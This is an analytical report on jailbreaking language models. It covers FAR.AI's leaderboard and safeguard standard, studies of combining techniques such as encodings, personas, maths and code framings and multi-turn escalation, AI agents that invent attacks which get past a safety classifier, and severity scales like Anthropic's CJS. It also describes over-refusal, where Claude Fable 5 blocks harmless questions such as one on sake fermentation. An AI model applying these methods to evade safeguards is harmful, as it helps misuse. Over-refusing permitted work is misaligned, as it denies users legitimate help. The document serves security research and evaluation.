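FAR.AI turned this reasoning into a rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. It covers the 67 techniques and the ways of combining them in the five domains. To meet the standard, a developer must have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards such that "no known or readily discoverable instance" of these attacks can reliably get detailed harmful help from the model.

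The words "readily discoverable" extend the standard to attacks that nobody has used yet but that someone could easily find. On the leaderboard, "reliably" means success on three quarters of a domain's requests, and a model does well if neither set of attacks contains a combination that reaches that level. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did well, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

This standard is lenient in several ways. An attack that worked on 70% of the explosives requests would not count as universal. The standard also excludes "dynamic" attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly adjusts the prompt based on the target's responses. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models, but say they left them out because running them at this scale would cost too much. According to the launch post, FAR.AI also held back some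 of its attacks.

For these reasons FAR.AI calls the standard a floor. If a model fails, an attacker can break it with methods that competitors already resist, but a model that passes may still be insecure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

Outside researchers mostly welcomed the results. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at Cambridge, called the study "timely and rigorous" in FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), and said layered defences should become best practice across the industry. Anka Reuel, a Stanford computer scientist who works on AI policy, said Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards should be the default for all models, and asked why some companies use them while others don't. But Rohin Shah, who directs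 AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the study wasn't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe.

The standard is also one organisation's proposal. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. A developer could therefore say it had no shared rule to follow. That is a fair defence if the developer missed a particular threshold, but a poor one if it never tested combinations.

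### Training to the test

If developers know which 67 techniques FAR.AI uses, they can train their models to refuse those while leaving the models vulnerable to new ones. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of the report before publication, so they have the information to do this.

Timm and colleagues have a partial answer. They can keep drawing new combinations from a very large space rather than test a fixed list of prompts, and they plan to revise the techniques as attackers and defenders develop new ones. They also want developers to train against these attacks, and suggest that the toolkit could generate millions of examples. A model that learns to resist 100 million combinations is meaningfully safer, even if its developer only wanted a high leaderboard score.

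This works only if the training carries over to techniques outside the collection. A natural test would be to keep some techniques secret and check whether models that resist the public ones also resist the secret ones. Gray Swan, a security company that runs its own benchmarks, keeps its test items private for a similar reason. FAR.AI has held back some attacks, which could make such a comparison possible, but the published counts don't include one.

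Attackers will probably also adapt. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, Davies says that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. If so, any fixed collection of techniques will represent real attackers less accurately over time, and a developer will learn little from continuing to pass an old version of the test.

The lack of dynamic attacks is a bigger problem. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, May 2026) reported on Cisco's tests of 15 closed models, which compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies. Switching from single prompts to adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate from low single digits to between 11% and 16% for Claude models, from low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, and from about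 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. The rate fell for Amazon's Nova models, so the two tests ranked the models differently.

Cisco tested earlier models than FAR.AI did and measured success differently, so these figures don't show that Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would fail in the same way. But they do raise a difficulty for the default view. Most of the successful conversations relied on familiar strategies, such as adopting a persona, rewording a refused request, splitting up the information and escalating gradually. If a combination is foreseeable because its parts are public, then these attacks are foreseeable too. The Minimal Standard leaves out dynamic attacks because they are expensive to test, but the expense doesn't affect whether a developer should expect them.

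### How much skill the attacks needed

When an expert guided the choice of combinations, about 77% of the attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work across three or more domains, which Gleave attributes to people being better than automated search at recognising patterns that generalise. So combining techniques well takes skill, and the most effective attacks may not have been obvious.

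Timm and colleagues reply that the expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed. They paired each of the two weaker models with each of the five domains, then ranked the ten pairings by average success rate, once for random attacks and once for expert attacks. The two rankings were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order.

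This shows that a developer could use a random search to find where its model was weak, but not that the search would have found the same attacks as the expert, since two quite different attacks could both succeed mainly in chemistry.

A better reply to the objection is that foreseeability depends on what the developer could have anticipated, not on the attacker's skill. An attacker may be an amateur, but frontier developers employ professional red teams. A single experienced red-teamer at FAR.AI wrote 500 combinations, and more than three quarters of them worked on Grok 4.5. At least for that model, an expert could have named many particular combinations that were likely to work. The attacks were therefore close to foreseeable as individual instances, which is more than the default view requires.

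The expert had some advantages that an outsider lacks. FAR.AI had already collected the techniques, rewritten most of them and built the software for combining them. It had also invented a few of them itself, although the press release describes the whole collection as publicly documented. The estimates of $58 and $278 therefore don't show what an attack would cost someone starting from nothing. But a developer can do the same preparation, and needs to do it only once for many models.

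### Beyond the four models

Four models are a small sample, and the claim that defences "already run elsewhere" rests on two companies. Outside the headline results, Timm and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. They found no universal jailbreaks in the first two, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's results aren't limited to one model each. The newer Grok 4.5 was not reliably safer than Grok 4.3. It no longer had the older model's weakness in biology, but it was about as vulnerable or more so in the other four domains.

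Other rankings are broadly similar. In August 2026, F5 Labs' *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* gave Claude Fable 5 a security score of 98.01 and ranked Grok 4.5 last, with 45.20. Grok 4.3 had scored 70.28. Both F5 and FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 much weaker, which is useful because F5 sells security products and uses a different method from FAR.AI.

F5 Labs' later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, with a score of 93.31. If that reflects a real improvement, it supports FAR.AI's claim that developers can fix these weaknesses with existing methods, and the July results are a poor guide to SpaceXAI's current models.

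Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers many more systems, with results for 54 models on chemical and biological misuse. It estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, using both single prompts and conversations. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, which Gray Swan reported on in November 2026, had a success rate of 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 1.4% for chemical misuse. These rates can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's, because an attack that works on 6% of attempts is far from universal, but they show that differences between developers persist in newer models.

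The default view is harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Combined attacks on these models are foreseeable, but users can leave out the classifiers, so the developer can't rely on the same defences that protect Claude Fable 5. Gleave said that his team tests every frontier open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI has left these models off the first version of the leaderboard while it works out a fair standard.

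### FAR.AI's own interests

FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as independent, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave disclose that FAR.AI does pre-release testing for developers. One of its funders, the AI Safety Fund, is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include three of the four companies FAR.AI compared. FAR.AI also has an interest in seeing its proposed standard adopted.

There is no sign that FAR.AI adjusted its results to please anyone. It published unflattering findings about Google DeepMind, gave all the companies the same chance to correct errors, and explained its method in detail. A subtler problem is that some developers may already have fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI is good at finding. Timm and colleagues mention that their team had recently tested the stronger companies' safeguards and found them much more robust than earlier versions. If those companies had seen FAR.AI's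 attacks and fixed the weaknesses, they would do better on its later tests, and the results would overstate how well they resist other attackers. This is speculation, but it is one reason to value rankings by organisations that use different attacks.

### What the defences cost

Some companies stop these attacks, which shows that it is possible, but their models may refuse legitimate requests as a result. Gleave said that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a sensitive biology question and switched him to a less capable model. FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks don't measure this side effect. The Artificial Analysis index is meant to, by measuring both how well models answer harmless requests and how well they refuse harmful ones.

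Refusing legitimate requests probably does the most commercial harm in cyber. A company can turn away some curious brewers without losing much business, but Gleave points out that writing malicious software can closely resemble writing ordinary system software, and AI companies make much of their money from programming tools. A developer might reasonably accept more risk there than in biology, and so decide not to block every combined attack it foresaw. That decision may not be a failing, and if it is, it is a different one from not having tested for the attacks.

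This defence covers only requests that might have a legitimate purpose. FAR.AI tried to exclude those, although its outside experts disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives questions. Timm and colleagues also asked each of the four models to classify all 360 requests as harmful or harmless, and counted refusals as "harmful". Only one of the 1,440 classifications was "harmless".

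## The view that a combination can be a new attack

One view is that a combination can be a new attack because techniques can strengthen or spoil each other in ways nobody discovers until they try them together. This contradicts the default view that anyone who knows the parts of an attack has good reason to expect the whole. A developer might know every technique in a public collection and still not know which pairs will work. By this reasoning, the stranger's paper-boat attack was new even though it combined four known techniques.

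Many researchers write as if they hold this view, calling their attacks "novel" while describing them as combinations of published techniques. Whether "novel" is accurate depends on how often combinations behave differently from the techniques they combine. Several studies have measured this, though mostly on models that are now old.

### When the parts don't predict the whole

Suppose the paper-boat developer finds that a story framing works on 3% of forbidden requests and an encoding works on 4%. If the two together worked on 7%, nobody should be surprised, because an attacker might do as well by trying them in turn. If together they worked on 60%, the developer's tests would have given no warning, because the separate results would have been the same even if the combination had never worked.

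On this view, the 60% pair is a new attack because foreseeing a result requires grounds for expecting it. The developer had only facts about the individual techniques, which were compatible with almost any result for the pair. Jumps like this happen, as when Wei and colleagues encoded both the request and GPT-4's reply.

The argument from interaction is better than the argument that a combination is new because nobody has used it before. If lack of prior use were enough, changing one word of a famous jailbreak would produce a new attack. Interaction is a more selective test, under which the 60% pair would be new but the 7% pair would not.

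Even when interactions are unpredictable, a developer may have good reason to think that some pairs will jump to 60%, in which case it can test pairs to find them. If anything, unpredictable interactions make it less reasonable to test techniques only one at a time, because the results for individual techniques are then a poor guide to the results for combinations. Unpredictability excuses a developer only if the necessary search was too big to carry out, or if the developer made a serious search and found nothing.

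### Three papers that claim novelty

*H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small programming language in which every jailbreak is a chain of simple text changes, along with software that searches for effective chains. In each round, a language model receives 15 example chains and generates 20 more. The software tests each new chain on five harmful requests and adds the chains with above-average success to its pool of examples. The result was a dataset of 15,891 attacks aimed at six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers call all of them novel and count 2,656 as successful, meaning that each had an estimated success rate of at least 40%.

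That count is less reliable than it looks. If the estimates come from the five requests used in the search, 40% means two successes. An attack that works on only 20% of requests would succeed at least twice in five tries about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.26). Also, when the researchers compared the automated grader with human labels, 28% of the responses it had marked as harmful were not.

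A smaller test on 50 requests is more reliable. It compared the ten best synthesized attacks for each model with 22 existing ones. On GPT-4o, the best existing attack worked on 44% of the requests and the best synthesized attack on 94%. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 2% and 44%.

These attacks were new mostly in how they arranged their building blocks. Doumbouya and colleagues describe one of their examples as a novel composition and parameterization of building blocks, and most of the building blocks came from earlier papers. The search did sometimes introduce codes missing from its starting examples, such as Morse code and Pig Latin, but these are well known. The formal language and the search method were also new, but an attack isn't unforeseeable just because a new search method found it.

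Two other results better support the view that a combination can be new. Nearly identical attacks sometimes had very different success rates, so knowing roughly what a chain contains is not enough to predict how well it works. The best attacks on one model were rarely as effective on the others. The ten best attacks on Llama 3 70B did not carry over even to Llama 3 8B, a smaller model from the same family, so a developer could have studied every successful attack on a competitor's model and still not known which would work on its own model.

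During the experiments, Anthropic noticed the repeated harmful outputs and put extra filters on the researchers' account, so the Claude figures come from a more protected system than ordinary users would have had. This matters for foreseeability because an outsider who tries thousands of combinations may be noticed and lose access, a risk that a developer searching its own model doesn't face.

A year later, *CoP* ("Composition of Principles"; Xiong, Chen and Ho, 2025) used an AI agent to combine techniques. People write the principles, seven in this case, such as expanding a prompt or changing its style. The agent chooses one or more, writes a prompt and revises it for up to 20 rounds according to a judge's scores. Promptfoo's database entry on novel jailbreaks from human-written principles describes a very similar method.

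Xiong and colleagues say that CoP's success rate was up to 19 times the best earlier single-turn rate. That figure comes from a test of one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 50 requests. CoP succeeded on 19 of them (38%) and the best rival method on one (2%). The comparison leaves out AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest rival on most other models, because no published result for Claude was available. On GPT-4, where the researchers did include it, AutoDAN-Turbo reached 88.5% and CoP 88.75%, a difference of one request out of 400.

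These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of combining principles, because CoP differs from the other methods in several ways, including the agent it uses, how it first rewrites a request and how it scores each attempt. Combining may not be the main reason for its success. Among successful attacks on six other models, the most common strategy was a single principle, expansion, which accounted for 12%. The most common pair, expansion with an inserted phrase, accounted for 9.8%. So CoP is new largely because an agent chooses the principles, which are themselves ordinary.

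*EquaCode* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026), a paper from the AI conference AAAI, makes the boldest claim of the three, that its attack is the first to use multiple strategies. Taken literally, this is wrong, since Wei and colleagues tested combined attacks in 2023, and both h4rm3l and CoP combined techniques automatically. The specific pair may be new. One part presents a harmful request as a mathematical problem, and the other presents it as a programming task. Liang and colleagues stress that this is "not a simple combination", because they designed the two parts to fit together.

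They also say that the result is greater than the sum of its parts. Unlike most such claims, this one can be checked, because they tested each part alone and both together on 50 requests. The table also shows the largest share of requests that the two parts could have covered if an attacker had tried them separately, which is the sum of their success rates, capped at 100%.

| Model | Maths part alone | Code part alone | Most the parts could cover separately | Both together |
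|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42% | 66% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 54% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 26% | 42% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 54% | 86% | 70% |

The claim is clearly true of GPT-4o mini. The combination worked on 37 of the 50 requests, and the two techniques used separately could have worked on at most 21, so at least 16 requests succeeded only with the combination. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives a minimum of two such requests, which may be noise. On GPT-4 Turbo, the combination did no better than the code technique alone. On Llama 3.1 70B, it did about as well as an attacker would expect from trying two unrelated techniques in turn (69%). The two techniques therefore interacted strongly on one model and perhaps not at all on another.

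The GPT-4o mini result also complicates the theory of why techniques add up. Under that theory, two techniques that exploit the same weakness should overlap. Both parts of EquaCode exploit mismatched generalization, by putting the request in a form that safety training rarely covers, yet together they worked far better than either alone. A developer who used the theory to choose which pairs to test might have skipped this one.

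The same theory made the attack easier to expect in a broader sense. Liang and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalization as the starting point for their design. They reason that models probably have weaknesses in mathematics and code because developers do most safety training in ordinary language. A red team could have reasoned the same way from the same public paper.

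### How often combinations beat their parts

Papers about successful attacks are a biased sample, because few people write up a combination that failed. A better test is to try every pair from a list of techniques and count the results. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compositional Jailbreaking* with 12 common techniques, including translation, role-play, fictional scenarios and obfuscation. They tested each pair in both orders, 132 combinations in total, with 520 harmful requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. They didn't test chains of three or more techniques.

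Most of the techniques were weak alone. Their average success rate was 7% on GPT-4, 12% on DeepSeek and 15% on GPT-3.5. The exception was the fictional scenario, which worked on 47% to 70% of requests.

A pair counted as a success only if both techniques were recognisable in the final prompt and the pair succeeded more often than either technique alone. Between 5% and 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) met both conditions, depending on the model. No pair outperformed both of its techniques on all three models.

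Bugnot and colleagues conclude that successful combinations are the exception and that these models largely resist simple two-step attacks. Their figures support the first conclusion for this list of techniques and this way of chaining them. The second conclusion is less well supported because of how they counted.

A language model carried out each rewriting step, and it often lost one technique while applying the other. When obfuscation came first, for example, the next step usually destroyed it. The researchers then excluded every pair whose techniques had survived together in fewer prompts than the median for that model (134 of the 520 requests on DeepSeek). This rule removes about half of the pairs regardless of the data, so their statement that roughly half of the pairs kept both techniques only reflects the rule.

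The excluded pairs still count in the total of 132. Among the pairs that the researchers compared with their parts, the share that beat both was about twice as high, roughly 10% to 28%. When the rewriting model scrambles a prompt, the failure is not evidence about the target model's safeguards. A more careful attacker, or ordinary encoding software, could have kept both techniques intact.

The rule for deciding that a pair beat its parts has problems in both directions:

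- It can be too easy to satisfy. Obfuscation and prompt injection (telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions) each had a success rate of 0.0% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a single success would have been enough for that pair to count as an improvement.
- It can be too hard. Any pair that includes the fictional scenario has to beat a technique that already works about half the time or more, and 22 of the 132 pairs include it.
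- It compares different sets of requests. The rate for a pair covers only the prompts in which both techniques survived, while the rate for each technique covers all 520.
- It ignores which requests an attack works on. A pair could succeed on requests that defeat both of its parts and still have a lower overall rate than one of them.

The figures also don't separate interference from no effect. If one technique works on 12% of requests and another on 3%, a pair that works on 12% does no better than the stronger technique alone, and a pair that works on 1% does worse than either, but the study would record both pairs as failures. Bugnot and colleagues write that interference and cancellation were common, and some of their examples are convincing. When they paired prompt injection with obfuscation, translation, encryption or paraphrasing, most of the prompts still contained both techniques,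 but fewer than 1% of those prompts worked. They don't say how many of the 132 pairs showed interference, though.

Some pairs did better than one of their techniques but worse than the other alone. For example, adding a fictional scenario after a weak technique raised the success rate well above that of the weak technique, but the fictional scenario alone did better still. An evaluator who compared the pair only with the weak technique would have reported a powerful interaction, even though the weak technique made the fictional scenario less effective.

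In these results, techniques that change a request's meaning or setting, such as feeding the model false claims, usually survived a second rewrite, while those that change its spelling or format usually didn't if they were applied first. A developer could use this pattern to help predict which chains of techniques will stay intact. The pattern is less useful for predicting which of those chains will get past a particular model, which is what matters for foreseeability.

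Random combinations can also be quite effective without any interaction. In *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, Huang (2024) collected 20 reversible ways of encoding text, including ciphers, Morse code and reversed words. Ordinary software applied the encodings, following a few rules about their order, so none was lost. For each of 320 harmful requests, Huang drew 25 random chains of encodings and counted the request as jailbroken if at least one chain worked.

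By this measure, the attack succeeded on 84% of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 88% for GPT-4o and 91% for Claude 3 Opus. Most of this success came from retrying, and a single random chain had a low success rate. The 84% implies that at least about 7% of chains worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for an average request (if exactly 7% worked for every request, 25 draws would succeed 1 − 0.93²⁵ ≈ 84% of the time).

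Huang also tried the 20 encodings one at a time and counted a request as jailbroken if any of them worked. This did about as well as the random chains, and much better than any single encoding. He concludes that a random chain may be about as effective, on average, as a single encoding. Chaining therefore gave the attacker far more attacks, but not noticeably stronger ones.

That makes it harder to call each chain a new attack. Nobody could have predicted which chain would work on a particular request, but a tester could easily have found one within 25 tries. Blocking the chains that worked would also do little good, because thousands of others remain.

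### Safeguards tested one at a time

The same difficulty arises when a developer tests its protections separately. Liang and colleagues tried EquaCode against several filters. It got past one of Meta's Llama Guard classifiers every time and a later version 68% of the time, but it got past filters that read the model's answer only 14% of the time.

An evaluator might want to know how often EquaCode would succeed against GPT-4o mini behind the classifier that misses 68% of the prompts. In the main experiment, EquaCode succeeded on 81% of 520 requests against that model alone. The success rate against both protections could be as high as 68% if the classifier mostly stops prompts that the model would have refused anyway, or as low as 49% if it mostly stops prompts that the model would have answered. Multiplying the two rates gives 55%, but that is correct only if the two protections fail independently.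 Testing them separately can't show which figure is right.

This example concerns one fixed attack, so the possible error is moderate. The error could be much larger if the attacker used a different technique against each layer. A developer that tested each layer alone would have no basis for saying an attack on the whole system was unexpected.

### New attacks made from old ones

Those who hold the default view can reply that apparently new attacks are mostly old ones rearranged. The best evidence for this comes from *Claudini* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents tried to invent better attacks. The agents started with more than 30 published attack methods and their results. In a typical run, they went through about 100 rounds of proposing a new method, testing it and studying the result.

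Unlike the stacked prompts in the rest of this discussion, these methods are algorithms that search for a short string of text that pushes the model towards a chosen output when added to a prompt. They need access to the model's internals. *Claudini* is therefore evidence about how people and machines invent attack methods, and only indirectly about role-play and encodings.

The agents' best method got 32 of 40 dangerous requests past a safety classifier that OpenAI had released for anyone to download, while the best existing method got 19 past. The agents' best methods also succeeded on every test against a model that Meta had trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it reads, even though the agents had developed these methods on other models and for a different task. The best existing method, after automated tuning, succeeded on 82% of those tests.

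Yet when the researchers traced the source of the improvements, they found that the agents had mostly merged ideas from two or more published methods and then adjusted the settings. The few ideas that seemed really new were ways to get a stuck search moving again. The researchers write that they "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty". The library of published methods also mattered a great deal. When an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 started with only one published method, its lowest error on a test task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the whole library. It had internet access in both cases.

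An agent given a library of methods and asked to improve on them will probably recombine them, and the researchers suspect that their set-up discouraged more original work. The experiment therefore shows that recombination is enough to produce much better attacks, but not that attackers never do anything else.

The reply also does not address part of the argument from interaction. An attack made entirely of known parts can have an effect that nobody expected. In *Claudini*, for example, one change to an existing method produced a very poor version, with an error of 9.1. Merging it with a different version, whose error was 0.54, and tuning the result brought the error down to 0.12. Anyone who discarded ideas that did badly at first would have lost part of the best method in the run.

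The experiment does undermine the idea that developers cannot find combinations like this. An agent found this one by trial and error, starting from published methods, so nobody had to predict that the merger would work. A developer can run the same kind of agent on its own model. The developer of a closed model can do this more easily than an outsider, because only the developer can inspect the model's internals. The researchers argue that anyone who claims that a defence is robust should first test it against automated research of this kind.

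### What a developer could have expected

These results have different implications for the class of attack and for the particular attack.

| Evidence | Foreseeable as a class | Foreseeable as an instance |
|---|---|---|
| Doumbouya and colleagues | Yes, on all six models | Seldom from results on another model |
| Xiong and colleagues | Yes, since seven ordinary principles were enough | Doubtful, since the agent chose a mix for each request |
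| Liang and colleagues | Yes, from a theory published in 2023 | Not from the separate results on GPT-4o mini |
| Bugnot and colleagues | Yes, since some pairs beat both parts on every model | Not by prediction, but a test of all 132 pairs would find them |
| Huang | Yes | No particular chain, but 25 random tries usually found one |
| *Claudini* | Yes, for anyone with the published methods | Mixed |

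The entry for *Claudini* is mixed because its agents converged in one case and diverged in another. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, models from different companies, independently arrived at the same idea for their best methods. If two searchers who can't see each other's work find the same combination, a third might reasonably have found it too. But when the researchers ran the Claude agent twice against OpenAI's classifier, it produced two very different methods. A developer who had done only one of those runs and fixed what it found might have had no warning of the other method.

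There is little support for the view that combinations are new as a class, and more for the view that a particular combination can be new. Most of the evidence for the latter, however, comes from models on which a modest search would have found something similar. An attack on such a model may be new in that nobody had predicted it, but the developer could still have discovered the weakness before release.

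The view is much more convincing when the model is well protected. FAR.AI searched for a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and found none. If someone now found one by adding a fourth public technique to three others, it would be strange to say Anthropic should have expected that combination because all four techniques were on a list. None of the interaction studies covers a model this resistant, so there is no good estimate of how often weak techniques suddenly become effective against such a model when combined.

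Even a combination that counts as new doesn't stay new for long. Liang and colleagues put their prompt templates in a public code repository, and Doumbouya and colleagues released their dataset of attacks. Since then, developers have been able to test those exact combinations without having to predict them. If the paper-boat stranger had posted the attack on a forum a month before the model's release, the developer could no longer argue that the attack's four parts interacted in a surprising way.

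## The view that severity matters more than novelty

Some companies and researchers think developers should judge a jailbreak by what it lets someone do, how widely it works and how much effort it takes, rather than by whether it is new. When a developer learns that someone has combined four public techniques to get past its safeguards, knowing whether the combination was new doesn't help it much in deciding how urgently to respond. The same three criteria could also guide what a developer tests before release.

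Two 2026 rating scales for jailbreaks, one from Anthropic and one from the Frontier Model Forum, take this approach and give no points for novelty. Microsoft similarly advises companies to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the technique alone, according to Kumari's Business Standard article *Explained*.

### Why some jailbreaks get through

The argument starts from the claim that no current safeguard stops every jailbreak. In December 2025, Davies of UK AISI reported that every frontier model was still vulnerable, though developers had made attacks much slower. Within six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies credits this to investment in engineering. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so developers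 can't expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

Evidence from later models is similar. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol among their 1,500 combinations, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. In Gray Swan's tests of chemical misuse, 1.4% of single attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts aren't independent, and account monitoring might catch someone who made 50 of them. But persistence does seem to help. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

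Classifiers make jailbreaks less likely to succeed but don't stop them all. Kumari reports that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both prompts and answers, cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, so about 440 still worked. MLCommons tested 39 models and found that all of them did worse under jailbreak attack than on ordinary safety tests, although this is weaker evidence because even a small drop would count.

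None of this proves that perfect resistance is impossible. A developer could get close to it by refusing every request that looked remotely suspicious. In a July 2026 post about Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block for being too close to dangerous ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin stops more attacks, but it also blocks more requests from people trying to protect their own software. The claim is therefore best understood to be that no developer has shown it can stop every jailbreak and still answer most legitimate questions.

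A developer with weak safeguards can misuse the claim that every model is vulnerable by saying that its competitors have the same problem. But a jailbreak that takes ten minutes is a much bigger problem than one that takes seven hours, and people who focus on severity can account for this difference because effort is one of the things they measure.

### Ranking attacks by what they unlock

If some jailbreaks will always get through, and most of them use public techniques, a developer learns little from finding that the latest one does too. The developer has limited staff and has to decide which jailbreak to fix first, and novelty is a poor guide to that decision.

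"Do Anything Now" (DAN), one of the most famous early jailbreaks, shows why. It dates from the launch of ChatGPT and told the model to ignore its rules. CNAS (2026) describes it as universal, since people could add it to almost any question on any forbidden subject. It was also fairly new at the time, but the first version of ChatGPT probably couldn't give a skilled attacker much that was hard to get elsewhere. An unoriginal combination of a persona and an encoding could do far more damage today if it worked on a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software.

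Software security teams already put severity ahead of novelty. They use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws by features such as how easily an attacker can exploit them and what the attacker gains. A kind of flaw that programmers have been introducing for decades can still get a critical rating if it lets someone take over a server. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that Anthropic explicitly modelled its proposal on CVSS, and describes this as AI companies reaching a conclusion that security teams reached years ago.

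Rating jailbreaks by severity also avoids some disputes over whether a jailbreak counts as new. If two people independently report jailbreaks that differ only in their encoding, a red team can rate both without deciding whether the later report is a duplicate.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale shortly after a dispute over an alleged narrow jailbreak, which had led the US government to suspend access to Fable 5. Anthropic said it wanted developers and governments to be able to discuss the risk of each jailbreak in consistent terms. The scale has five levels. CJS-0 is for informational findings, and CJS-1 to CJS-4 run from low to critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

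A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score is 4, for output at the level of a domain expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
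- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and so does one that is so easy to find that it might as well be public. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

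The reviewer adds up the scores and converts the total into a level. If the capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is public and works on everything.

The capability gain axis concerns skill at hacking, while the ease of weaponization axis concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak could be very valuable to expert hackers but still be hard to use because it takes skill at steering a model through a long conversation. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If the model produces a hundred supposed flaws and only an expert can pick out the three real ones, the gain is lower because the attacker still has to supply most of the expertise.

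Reviewers can raise the resulting level if they think the calculation underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it. The jailbreak might have produced something severe enough to need a response on its own, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. It might exploit a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch. Or it might link with other open findings and make the combined risk materially worse.

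The reason about linked findings applies especially to combined attacks. An open finding is a weakness that has been reported but not yet fixed, so under this rule a connection to a known problem counts against the developer's system. A developer that dismissed a report as "just another use of something we already knew about" would be wrongly counting that connection in the system's favor.

In practice, however, the linking rule helps only if a reviewer thinks to try the techniques together. In Wei and colleagues' tests on Claude v1.3, encoding only the question or only the reply achieved almost nothing, but encoding both worked on more than a third of the requests. If two people had reported the techniques separately, a reviewer would probably have given both reports a low priority. It is also unclear how the rule fits with the stop at zero, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing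 on its own could still be the missing part of a serious attack.

### A moving baseline

Capability gain depends on what attackers already have, so the same jailbreak can be critical one year and irrelevant a few years later. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in logging software that a huge number of programs used. The flaw became public in December 2021.

In each of Anthropic's three examples, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the same flaw, Log4Shell. Two of the examples involve a hypothetical model in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the jailbreak is serious. The other involves a present-day model. Log4Shell is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

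Anthropic uses similar reasoning to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It tries to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but thinks it is good for the model to find and fix flaws that many of those models could find.

A moving baseline makes sense for a security team deciding what to fix today, but it is a less fair measure of how well a developer has done, because the rating depends partly on what competitors do. Suppose another company releases an equally capable model with almost no safeguards. Attackers can get the same help there, so jailbreaks of the better-protected model gain them less and get lower ratings, even though its safeguards haven't improved. If every developer set its priorities this way, each careless release would give all the others a reason to do less. The rule against lowering a score doesn't seem to prevent this, because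 it limits the reviewer's discretion only within one assessment, and a later assessment would start from the new baseline.

### The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

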